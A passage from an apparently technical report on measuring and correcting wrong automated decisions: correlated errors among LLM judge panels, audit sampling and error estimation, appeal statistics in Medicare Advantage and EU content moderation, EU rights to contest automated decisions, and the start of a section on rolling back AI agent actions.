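| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

Ten models at ρ = 0.5 count as about 1.8, and no number of models at that correlation can count as more than two.

The effective number is a useful warning, but it doesn't determine how often a unanimous verdict is wrong. Liu models shared errors by letting the difficulty of cases vary gradually, rather than assuming one cause that misleads every model. With the same 20% error rate and ρ of 0.44, a unanimous verdict from five models would be wrong about 7.5% of the time in that model, compared with 17% in the example. An operator who wants to know how far to trust unanimity has to count how often its own panel's unanimous verdicts are wrong.

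### How often real models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured, for every pair of models, how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. The data came from two public leaderboards that record each model's answers to multiple-choice questions. Stanford University's Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions, and a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face had 349 models and 12,032 questions.

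| | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate overall. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies did so about 60% of the time. According to the paper's regression, that rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 percentage points. The pattern also held in a third data set, where 20 models rated how well 1,800 pairs of CVs and job descriptions matched. Replacing weak models with strong ones should still reduce the number of mistakes, but the remaining ones will be harder to find by comparing answers.

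Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two.

They also tried using one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge (the model supplying the key), because any mistake they shared with the judge was marked correct. A bank that used a strong model to estimate its own weaker model's error rate would probably get too low a figure, and every q based on it would also be too low.

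These match rates don't carry over directly to account freezes. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two wrong models always match. The relevant measure there is how often models are wrong on the same cases. Kohli (2026) measured this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine models from seven companies and 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as right.

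The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes. The first five provided 1.96 of those, and the other four added only 0.22. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Unanimous answers were therefore right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from nine independent models of the same accuracy.

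Some of those errors may have occurred on questions where people disagree, since Kohli deliberately included many disputed pairs. But grouping the pairs by how much people disagreed explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent votes, or 13.5% with finer groups. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar data sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

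Models also share mistakes about the law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905.

Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, which is too strong. Although the vote included models with scores as low as 0.577, it beat 11 of the 15 models and the average score of 0.746. They also note that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and take this to mean that the group "knows" the answer. But at least one of 15 people guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7% of the time.

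Their hardest questions are more informative about shared causes of error. All 15 models failed five questions. One asked about an official resolution that the models had not received, and another concerned a contested point of legal doctrine. In two more, the right answer was "both" or "none", but models tended to choose a more concrete option. Adding more models of the same kind wouldn't have helped with the missing resolution, just as it can't help a bank that has never asked for a payslip.

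*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models as judges of answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning, with 64,824 verdicts per judge. The best judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. The study also tested all ten possible juries of three drawn from the five best judges, and the best jury was right 89.61% of the time. That gain of 0.06 points is smaller than the sampling error of about 0.12 points.

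The judges scored lower when they debated. The best debating group scored 87.04%, compared with 87.81% for the same model working alone, and groups of different models scored at least 3.29 points below their strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a judge with a confident wrong verdict can talk another out of a right one. Debate also makes the final votes less independent, so an operator should record each model's answer before any discussion.

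The judges in this study were given the correct answer and only had to decide whether another answer matched it. A bank's judge models have no correct answer to compare against, so the 89% doesn't indicate how well they would do. The study does show that a vote adds little when the judges' mistakes overlap.

### Where extra models help

Comparing a panel with its best member sets a high standard, because an operator may not know which member is best. The best member was Qwen3-32B in Kohli's main data set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the second. A bank that has no cases with known answers can't tell which model to trust, but a vote at least protects it from relying on a bad one.

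Different models can also clearly outperform one model run repeatedly. In Liu's main experiment, Qwen3-235B wrote twelve answers to each question, and one method chose the most common of these. The other method chose the answer that most models reached when Qwen and three models from other companies (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) solved the question separately.

| Test | Questions | Most common of one model's answers | Agreement among four models | Perfect choice from the twelve |
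|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 30 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 674 | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| GPQA (science) | 198 | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 1,000 | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

The OlympiadBench result is the most convincing of these. The 20-point gain on AIME is six problems, and the gain on GPQA could be due to chance. The GPQA scores are also not far above the 25% that guessing would give, so they are weak evidence about models that know the subject. Some of the improvement may come from the ability of the three added models. But Liu also compared models of similar accuracy, and attributes the gain to the models making different errors.

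Mathematics suits this method because there are many possible wrong answers. Let p be the chance that a model gets a particular question right, and let s be the chance that a wrong model gives one especially tempting wrong answer. If M models then err separately, the chance that all of them give that wrong answer is

s^M × E[(1 − p)^M],

where E is the average over all questions. On a yes-or-no question s is 1, so models that are all wrong always agree. If s is 0.3, five wrong models all give the tempting answer only 0.2% of the time. In Liu's tests, the panel agreed on a wrong answer for none of the AIME 2024 problems, 4% of the OlympiadBench problems and 14% of the multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro.

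A bank could use this by asking models who sent a deposit and why, instead of whether it looks like fraud. If five models separately identify it as the March salary from a particular employer, that is better evidence than five answers of "not fraud". Their agreement is still weak evidence if all five relied on the same mislabelled record, which would make s close to 1.

Choosing the models carefully can also help a little. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, tested 12 models on 8,366 true-or-false questions made from medical exam questions. They built a panel one model at a time, always adding the model whose answers gave the most new information about the correct answer. A panel of five was wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for panels chosen by accuracy alone. The best single model was wrong about 16.9% of the time, so using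 four more models reduced the error rate by only about 0.6 percentage points.

Turkmen and colleagues also calculate a limit that no number of models can beat. They assume that a model errs when a hidden score, which depends partly on the difficulty of the question, falls below a threshold. If each model has error rate ε and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, the lowest possible error rate is

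Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are wrong 20% of the time and have a ρ of 0.5, the limit is about 12%. Their estimates of ρ on the medical questions were about 0.7 to 0.8 for models from the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 for models from different families. These correlations are between hidden scores and are higher than the correlations between the errors themselves, so they shouldn't be used in the formula for effective votes.

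Another option is to give models that tend to err together less weight in the vote. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) reports that this made a panel of three judges more accurate than a simple majority vote. Kohli found that reweighting helped less. Two established methods, neither designed to handle shared errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting, even with access to the right answers.

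Operators can also save money through arbitration, in which two models judge each case and a third votes only if they disagree. The verdict is always the same as in a three-way vote, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that arbitration cost about half as much as asking all three models. They tested typed decision models, the kind that Brom audited, on 9,852 items with five types of error, such as false facts and failures to follow instructions.

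Arbitration also has the weaknesses of a vote. If the first two models make the same mistake, the third is not consulted. In this study, majority voting beat the best single model by about one point on two types of error and did worse on the other three.

A confidence cascade, in which the best model passed a case to the next best only when its own confidence was low, did better. It improved on the best single model by 1.9 to 3.3 points on three of the five types. The researchers chose how many cases to pass on using the same items they used to measure the improvement, which tends to overstate it, but choosing on separate items reduced accuracy by at most 0.52 points. On contradictions within a text, where confidence was less reliable, the best setting was to pass on no cases.

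### What a vote should do to q

Sasahara and colleagues show that disagreement is common even among ideal advisers, who are competent, unbiased and independent, so it doesn't mean that a panel has failed. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisers dissent in 61% of cases. With five advisers who are each right 80% of the time, at least one dissents in two cases out of three. If a bank sent every such case to a human reviewer, most reviews would only confirm the majority's answer.

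For ideal advisers, the strength of the evidence depends only on the margin. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and each adviser is right with probability p, the odds that the majority is right are

(p/(1 − p))^m,

where m is the number of votes for the majority minus the number against. With 14 advisers who are right 70% of the time, an 8–6 vote has a margin of two and is right 84.5% of the time. A 2–0 vote between two such advisers would be equally good evidence.

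This rule fails when errors have a shared cause, as the five-model example shows. In the table below, every model is wrong 20% of the time overall. The second column uses the shared cause that misleads all five models. In the last column, one case in nine is a trap that misleads each model 90% of the time, so a model occasionally gets such a case right.

| Vote | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, cause misleads all | Majority wrong, cause misleads most |
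|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0.1% | 17% | 12% |
| 4–1 | 1.5% | 0.2% | 11% |
| 3–2 | 20% | 11% | 19% |

If the original decision is one of the five votes and the other four models agree with it, q should fall, but by much less than in the independent column. In this example, it falls from 20% to 12% or 17%. If the models all read the same record, their agreement should hardly reduce the suspicion that the record itself is wrong. Agreement among five runs of one model should get even less weight than agreement among five different models.

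When the other four models all reject the original decision, q should rise sharply. The original is then the single vote in a 4–1 split, and the probability that it is wrong is 98.5%, 99.8% or 89%, depending on the column. This is strong evidence for reversal, even with correlated errors.

A close split leaves more doubt. After a 3–2 vote, q is between 11% and 20% if the original decision is on the winning side, and between 80% and 89% if it is on the losing side. These figures assume that all five models are equally accurate. If the two dissenters are much better than the other three, the majority may well be wrong. A close split is therefore a good reason to look for evidence that the models didn't have.

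A vote with a single dissenter is the hardest to interpret. If a shared cause of error always misleads every model, one dissent proves that the cause was absent, and the majority is almost certainly right. But if models sometimes avoid the error, the dissenter may be the one that did, and the majority is then almost as likely to be wrong as a unanimous panel. The vote count doesn't show which case applies, so the operator should read the dissenter's reasons.

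In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a program that lines up several models' reasoning, finds the points where it divides, and has another model compare the evidence for each branch. Voting always fails on problems where the majority is wrong but a minority has the right answer. The program correctly answered 65% of these problems in a test of school mathematics and 82% in a harder competition test. Across all the problems in four tests, including those where the majority was right, it was about 3 percentage points more accurate than voting.

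The experiment used small models, and mathematical steps are easier to compare than reasons for suspecting fraud. The approach still suits many reversals. If four models flag a deposit as suspicious and one attributes it to the customer's employer, the bank can resolve the disagreement by checking a single fact. Yang and colleagues warn that a judge may favour the more popular branch even when its evidence is weaker, so the bank shouldn't tell the judge how many models support each side.

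A dissent can also change the estimated cost of a mistake, L. Sasahara and colleagues advise keeping a minority's warning visible if it points to a serious risk. If one model notices that the frozen account pays for a customer's medical care, L might be $2,000 instead of $200. A $5 check would then be worthwhile if the probability of a mistake, q, was above about 0.25%, even if the dissent barely changed q.

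To measure how reliable the votes it collects are, the bank needs cases with known answers. Suppose it asks four other models about the 1,280 flagged freezes, then uses payslips to establish which freezes were wrong. These counts are invented.

| Other models supporting the freeze | Right freezes | Wrong freezes | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 720 | 80 | 10% |
| 3 | 160 | 60 | 27% |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
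| 1 | 20 | 60 | 75% |
| 0 | 10 | 70 | 88% |

On average, each model supports 91% of the right freezes and 52% of the wrong ones. If the bank treated the four votes as independent, it would calculate a q of 3.4% for a freeze that all four models support, but the true figure is 10%. A $10 check is worth making when q is above about 5%, so the bank would wrongly skip the check on all 800 accounts where the four models support the freeze.

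For later freezes like these, a $5 check is worthwhile whatever the vote, because q is between 2.6% and 95% in every row. The vote is useful mainly for deciding which accounts to check first, but it matters more when the bank can't check, for example because customers don't reply. Leaving all 1,280 freezes in place would cost $64,000. If the bank instead lifted the freezes that at most two of the other models support, where q is above the 34% threshold, the expected cost would fall to $37,800, even though 80 of the 260 lifted freezes would have been correct.

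## What audits and appeals show about past decisions

Confidence scores and votes give usable values of q only after someone has established which past decisions were wrong. Audits do this for a sample the operator chooses, while appeals do it for cases the affected people choose, so their results must be interpreted differently.

### Designing an audit

Medicare Advantage is a privately run version of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Its insurers often require doctors to get approval before giving a treatment. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's watchdog, estimated how many of the refused requests met Medicare's rules. Staff as well as software made the decisions, but an audit of an AI system could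 follow the same steps.

The auditor should define what counts as a fault before the review starts, or reviewers may adjust the definition to suit the cases they find. The Office asked whether each refused request met Medicare's coverage rules, but that test did not settle every case. One insurer refused a CT scan because the patient had not had an X-ray first. Medicare's national rule on CT scans has no such requirement, but officials said that insurers could add medical criteria that did not contradict the rules. No guidance explained what would count as a contradiction. The Office could therefore report that the request met Medicare's rules, but not whether the refusal was improper.

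The rules have since changed. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that a regulation that took effect in June 2023 forbids approval requirements that make coverage more restrictive than traditional Medicare's. An auditor who applied the new rule to the old refusals could find more of them improper, even though the insurers had made the same decisions.

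The definition must also specify what counts as a decision. The Office sampled 500 refusals and had to discard 70. Some were duplicate claims, and others were bills for services the insurer had already paid for under another arrangement.

The auditor should draw the sample at random from a complete list of decisions, because a sample of complaints or low scores shows only how often those cases are wrong. It often helps to divide the list into groups, called strata, and sample them at different rates. The Office reviewed 50 of the 5,177 refusals of approval by the two insurers that issued the most, and 120 of the 2,514 by the nine that issued the fewest. Each reviewed case represents about 104 refusals in the first group and about 21 in the second, so the auditor has to weight them differently.

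Reviewers also need better evidence than the system had, or they can do little more than repeat its judgement. The Office asked the insurers for complete medical records and followed up on missing ones, but it couldn't verify that the insurers had sent everything. An audit that relies on an AI system's own data is weaker still, because the reviewers work from any mistakes in that data, such as two customers' records merged into one.

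Reviewers should form a view before they learn what the system decided, because a plausible decision can sway them. Kaddour and colleagues suspected that this had happened to their reviewing agents. To hide the decision, the auditor has to mix in accounts that the system left alone, since a reviewer who receives only frozen accounts knows what the system decided about all of them. The auditor also has to remove confidence scores and flags from the files.

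The reviewer then needs to see the decision, because finding an execution error or a misapplied rule requires looking at what the system did. The Office's experts on Medicare's rules saw the insurers' reasons from the start because they had to check the rule each insurer had cited. That may have made them more inclined to agree with the insurers.

Two people should review each case separately, with a third to decide when they disagree. If each reviewer misjudges 5% of cases independently, the first two disagree about 9.5% of the time and the final verdict is wrong in 0.7% of cases. Reviewers can make the same mistakes, so the real improvement will usually be smaller.

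The Office normally counted a refusal as correct when a physician judged the refused care unnecessary. When the physician judged it necessary, three physicians discussed the case and had to agree. The panel could therefore remove mistaken findings against insurers, but it rarely saw the wrong refusals that the first physician had missed, so the estimated error rate was probably too low.

The Office estimated that 13.3% of refusals to approve treatment in advance were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 19.3%. For refusals to pay for treatment already given, the figure was 18.1%. After the Office asked about one unpaid physiotherapy claim, the insurer found that its software had selected the wrong tax number for the provider, and that the same fault might have affected 163 other claims outside the sample.

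### Estimating the number of wrong decisions

When an auditor samples some groups more heavily than others, the raw share of errors in the sample is misleading. For example, a detector might flag 1,280 of 10,000 decisions, such as the bank's account freezes, and the auditor might review 200 of the flagged decisions and 300 of the others.

| | Decisions | Audited | Found wrong | Share wrong | Estimated total wrong |
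|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,280 | 200 | 50 | 25% | 320 |
| Not flagged | 8,720 | 300 | 3 | 1% | 87 |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 53 | 4.1% (weighted) | 407 |

The weighted estimate applies each group's error rate to the size of that group:

1,280 × 50/200 + 8,720 × 3/300 ≈ 407.

Flagged cases make up 40% of the audited sample but only 12.8% of all decisions, so the sample's error rate of 10.6% (53 of 500) is far too high to apply to all decisions. Doing so would give an estimate of 1,060 wrong decisions.

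For the margin of error, let N be the number of decisions in a group, n the number audited and p the share found wrong. The standard error of the group's estimated total is

N × √(p(1 − p)/n),

or about 39 for the flagged group and 50 for the other. The combined standard error is √(39² + 50²), or about 64. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of roughly 280 to 530 wrong decisions, or 2.8% to 5.3%. This formula is unreliable when a group contains only three errors. A method better suited to small counts (combining Wilson intervals for the two groups) gives about 320 to 590.

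Sampling the groups separately was still worthwhile, because a simple random sample would need about 965 cases to get the same standard error as these 500.

Auditing only the flagged cases, where reviewers find an error in every fourth file, would miss the estimated 87 errors elsewhere, which are also the main source of uncertainty about the total. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt and colleagues checked only flagged cases when they looked for wrong labels in ten data sets used to test AI models. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, such as one that didn't seem to match its photo, and people then checked them. On average, about half of the flagged labels were wrong. The estimated error rate of 3.3% across the data sets is a lower bound, because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm had passed.

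The flags helped find errors, but changing every flagged label without checking it would have spoiled about as many correct labels as it fixed. The algorithms and data sets are several years old, so the share of flags that mark real errors may be different for newer ones. An operator can estimate that share for its own detector by auditing a random sample of its flags.

An audit that finds no errors still can't establish that there are none. If a share p of decisions is wrong, the chance of drawing n correct ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest error rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

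p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If all 300 unflagged cases had been right, the error rate in that group could still have been as high as 1%, or 87 decisions. An operator who wants to claim fewer than one error in 1,000 has to audit about 3,000 cases without finding one.

Reviewers' own mistakes distort the estimate most when errors are rare. Say that 1% of the unflagged decisions are wrong, and that reviewers recognise 90% of those but also condemn 2% of the correct ones. They would report an error rate of

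0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 2.9%,

nearly three times the true figure. An operator who had all 8,720 cases reviewed and reversed every decision that the reviewers condemned would undo about 173 right decisions and 78 wrong ones.

The auditor can correct the estimate by giving reviewers some cases with known answers. If they recognise a share s of wrong decisions and condemn a share f of right ones, the true error rate is

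(reported rate − f)/(s − f).

In the example, this correction brings 2.9% back to 1%. But it applies only to the total and can't identify which of the decisions judged wrong were actually right, so every decision judged wrong still needs a second review.

### Outcomes that the decision hides

Sometimes even careful reviewers can't tell whether a decision was right, because the decision prevented the event that would have shown whether it was. A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls this the selective labels problem, citing a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues whose main example was bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released.

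A frozen account is an easier case because a payslip can settle it. The problem mainly affects predictions, such as a lender's estimate of how many applicants of a certain kind would repay.

If a loan officer approves 600 of 1,000 applicants with the same credit score, and 540 of those approved (90%) repay, the 400 refused applicants might still have repaid at a different rate. The officer may have refused people who mentioned that they were about to lose their jobs, which the records don't show. Without further assumptions, anywhere from none to all of the 400 might have repaid, so the repayment rate for all 1,000 lies between 54% and 94%. Ignoring unrecorded factors of this kind leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations, according to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022).

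More recent work has not removed the difficulty. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible results when the decision-maker may have seen information missing from the records. To get a single estimate, it assumes that people with the same records have the same prospects whether or not they were selected, and that each kind of person had some chance of being selected.

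The first assumption, that decisions depended only on recorded information, is doubtful for a human loan officer. An automated lender may satisfy it, because its model uses only recorded information, but a fixed cut-off violates the second assumption, that similar applicants were sometimes approved and sometimes refused. If the model refuses everyone with a score below 600, no data exist on how such people repay. Data on approved applicants are a poor substitute. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites research in which tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresented how accurate and fair credit algorithms were for all applicants.

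*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reviews several partial remedies. One compares strict and lenient decision-makers who receive similar cases roughly at random. Suppose a lenient officer approves 800 of another 1,000 applicants, and 660 repay. Compared with the strict officer, that is 200 more loans and 120 more repayments. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, 60% of the extra applicants repay, far below the 90% that seemed a natural estimate. The comparison provides no information about the 200 people whom both would refuse. An operator could make a similar comparison by assigning cases at random to two versions of an AI system with different cut-offs.

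A second remedy, proposed by De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, is to infer missing outcomes from experts' decisions in cases where they consistently agree. If every loan officer would refuse a certain kind of applicant, the lender records that those applicants would have defaulted. This is reasonable if the officers are right, but any prejudice they all share would enter the data as fact. De-Arteaga and colleagues also suggest using the method to test whether a model trained on such data would be unreliable or discriminatory.

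The most direct remedy is to approve a random sample of the applicants the model would refuse. In the earlier loan example, 100 such loans would cost the lender about $18,000 if its estimate was right. If 90 of the 100 applicants repaid, the lender would make $3,000 and learn that its estimate was badly wrong. This experiment is much harder to justify when a mistake, such as releasing a dangerous defendant, could injure someone.

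### Appeals as a self-selected audit

Appeals also lead to reviews of past decisions, but the people affected choose which ones. KFF reports that Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the ones they reconsidered. Only about 9% of all refusals were successfully appealed, and 88.5% were never appealed, so the overturn rate doesn't show that four out of five refusals were wrong.

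In 2019, insurers overturned more than 80% of appealed refusals, whereas an audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General estimated that 13.3% of the requests refused in one week of that June met Medicare's rules. On this rough comparison, the overturn rate was about six times as high because people with a strong case are more likely to appeal. The audit also suggests that appeals leave most errors uncorrected, since insurers had reversed only about a fifth of these mistaken refusals within three months.

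Two imaginary insurers, each with 1,000 refusals, show how little the overturn rate reveals on its own.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 130 | 600 |
| Wrong refusals appealed, all overturned | 60 | 60 |
| Right refusals appealed, all upheld | 15 | 15 |
| Share of refusals appealed | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Overturn rate | 80% | 80% |
| Error rate | 13% | 60% |

Their appeal statistics are identical. Insurer B makes almost five times as many mistakes, but only one in ten of its wrongly refused patients appeals, compared with nearly half at Insurer A. In general, if the error rate is q, and people appeal against a share a of wrong decisions and b of right ones, the share of appeals that concern wrong decisions is

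qa/(qa + (1 − q)b).

The appeal statistics don't include a or b, so nobody can calculate q from them. An insurer can estimate q by auditing a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. In a sample of 200, Insurer A would expect to find about 15 wrong refusals and Insurer B about 117. Using the same weighting as before, the insurer can add the estimate for this group to the 60 overturned cases to get the total number of wrong refusals.

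An overturned decision may also have been right when the insurer made it. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document the insurer needed, which the doctor then supplied on appeal. The 2019 figures are consistent with many such cases. Patients appealed 7.5% of refusals that year and insurers overturned most of those, or more than 6% of all refusals, but the audit found that only 2.8% of refused requests met the rules and were later approved. This gap is weak evidence of such cases, because the two figures cover different groups of insurers and the audit counted only reversals within three months.

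Overturn rates also vary more than errors alone can easily explain. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) reports that in June 2024, 19 insurers refused 12% of requests for a place in a skilled nursing facility, where patients recover after a hospital stay. Patients appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers overturned 95% of those appealed. For long-term care hospitals, insurers overturned only 36%, according to the same office's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. The American Hospital Association gives a rate of 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, with individual insurers ranging from 14% to 86%.

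The Office reasonably takes the 95% as a sign that insurers refused some patients necessary care, and worries about the refusals that nobody appealed. When a first review fails almost every time someone questions it, there is good reason for an audit, even though the auditor can't use the 95% to predict how many errors to expect.

The appeal procedure affects how often refusals are overturned. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers overturned 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. In Medicare Advantage, when an insurer upholds a refusal on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The health department's watchdog has suggested that insurers may therefore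 look more carefully at first appeals, which would raise the overturn rate even if the original decisions were no different.

Appeals also tend to miss mistakes that benefit the person concerned. A customer who receives $400 instead of $40 has little reason to complain. An operator that learned about errors only from appeals would see wrongful refusals but almost no wrongful payments, so it might loosen its rules too far.

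### Appeals against content moderation

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users of online platforms a right to contest moderation decisions. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally.

Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up what the largest platforms and search engines reported for the second half of 2025. The companies reversed their decisions, at least in part, in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes. Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing to a self-graded error rate that the DSA provides, but differences between companies make it a poor measure of error. The shopping site SHEIN reversed 93.5% of its decisions and YouTube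 9.6%. SHEIN may remove products carelessly, or it may restore them once a seller supplies missing information. YouTube may make fewer mistakes, receive more baseless complaints or be slower to admit an error. It suspended 1.5 million users for manifestly unfounded complaints in those six months.

The approval rate for appeals also depends on which appeals are counted. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, reports that it approved 42% of users' appeals, but 10% of the appeals were duplicates. Excluding them raises the rate to 47%.

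Users can also take a dispute to an independent body, where platforms seem to do much worse. Maynard found that 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes decided in the same half-year went against the platform. He notes that stronger cases may be more likely to reach this stage, or that platforms may judge their own decisions too generously. Figures from one of these bodies suggest another explanation. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) divides its decisions from April 2025 to March 2026 as follows.

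| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after seeing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after seeing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Overturned by default | 7,378 | 72% |

The Centre can decide for the user by default if the platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days. Users won 88% of cases when these defaults are included, and 59% of cases in which the Centre could examine the content. Because a default depends on whether the platform cooperated, it isn't evidence of whether the platform moderated the post correctly.

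The 59% also depends on who brings disputes. About half of the cases in which the Centre saw the content concerned alleged hate speech that a platform had left up, and the Centre disagreed with the platform in 70% of those. It overturned 52% of decisions to remove content and 35% of account suspensions. The 35% may not be typical, because the Centre received the content in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspensions.

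Winning a dispute at Appeals Centre Europe doesn't guarantee a reversal, because its decisions aren't binding. The Centre says that platforms don't consistently report whether they have carried out its decisions.

Article 15 of the DSA separately requires platforms to report indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy and possible error rate. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) explains that the official templates specify accuracy, precision and recall for content removed automatically. Precision is the share of removed posts that deserved removal, which a platform can estimate by auditing a random sample of its removals. Recall is the share of posts deserving removal that the system removed, so estimating it also requires auditing posts the platform left up. The largest platforms must report accuracy separately for each official EU language, which is useful because Brom's results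 varied so much between languages.

### Rights to contest an automated decision

Three main provisions of European law deal with contested decisions. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) describes two routes for platform users, an internal complaint under Article 20 and an out-of-court settlement under Article 21. Article 20 requires platforms, apart from most small ones, to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Both the person whose post or account the platform restricted and the person who reported it can complain.

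Article 20 requires the platform to reverse a decision without undue delay if a complaint contains sufficient grounds for thinking the decision was wrong. Suitably qualified staff must supervise the process, and the platform can't decide complaints by automated means alone. A second model therefore can't reject complaints on its own, however accurate it is.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated processing of their personal data if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, put their side of the case and contest the decision. A law that authorises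 such decisions must provide its own suitable safeguards.

Article 22 doesn't state when the company must reverse the decision or how quickly. It also applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so the company may argue that an employee made the final decision. That argument is weak if the employee approves whatever the system recommends.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess whether someone can repay a loan, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and to stop the system safely. They should also be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start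 of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to reverse an output, but it gives the people affected no right to a reversal. Reversing an output is also easier than undoing everything that has followed from it. The Act's high-risk category for credit scoring excludes fraud detection, so a bank's account-freezing model wouldn't come under Article 14 on that ground, and its customers would have to rely on other law, such as the GDPR.

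## How AI agent systems carry out a reversal

Once an operator has decided to reverse an AI agent's action, a system has to find and run the right compensating transactions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, but only 27 (6%) offered any way to roll back decisions that the information had affected. None reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information had become corrupted, or what resources it took.

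The survey covers only some publications, and what they describe may differ from what companies use. But many of its searches targeted neglected subjects such as rollback, so 6% probably overstates rollback's share of the literature.

### Planning the compensations in advance

SagaLLM and Robust Agent Compensation (RAC) both apply sagas to AI agents. In a saga, each step has its own compensating transaction. The two systems differ in when they determine what to undo. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) describes a system that prepares the compensations before the agents act. Its example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a $5,000 budget.

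1. A language model drafts several itineraries, and the user asks for changes and picks one.
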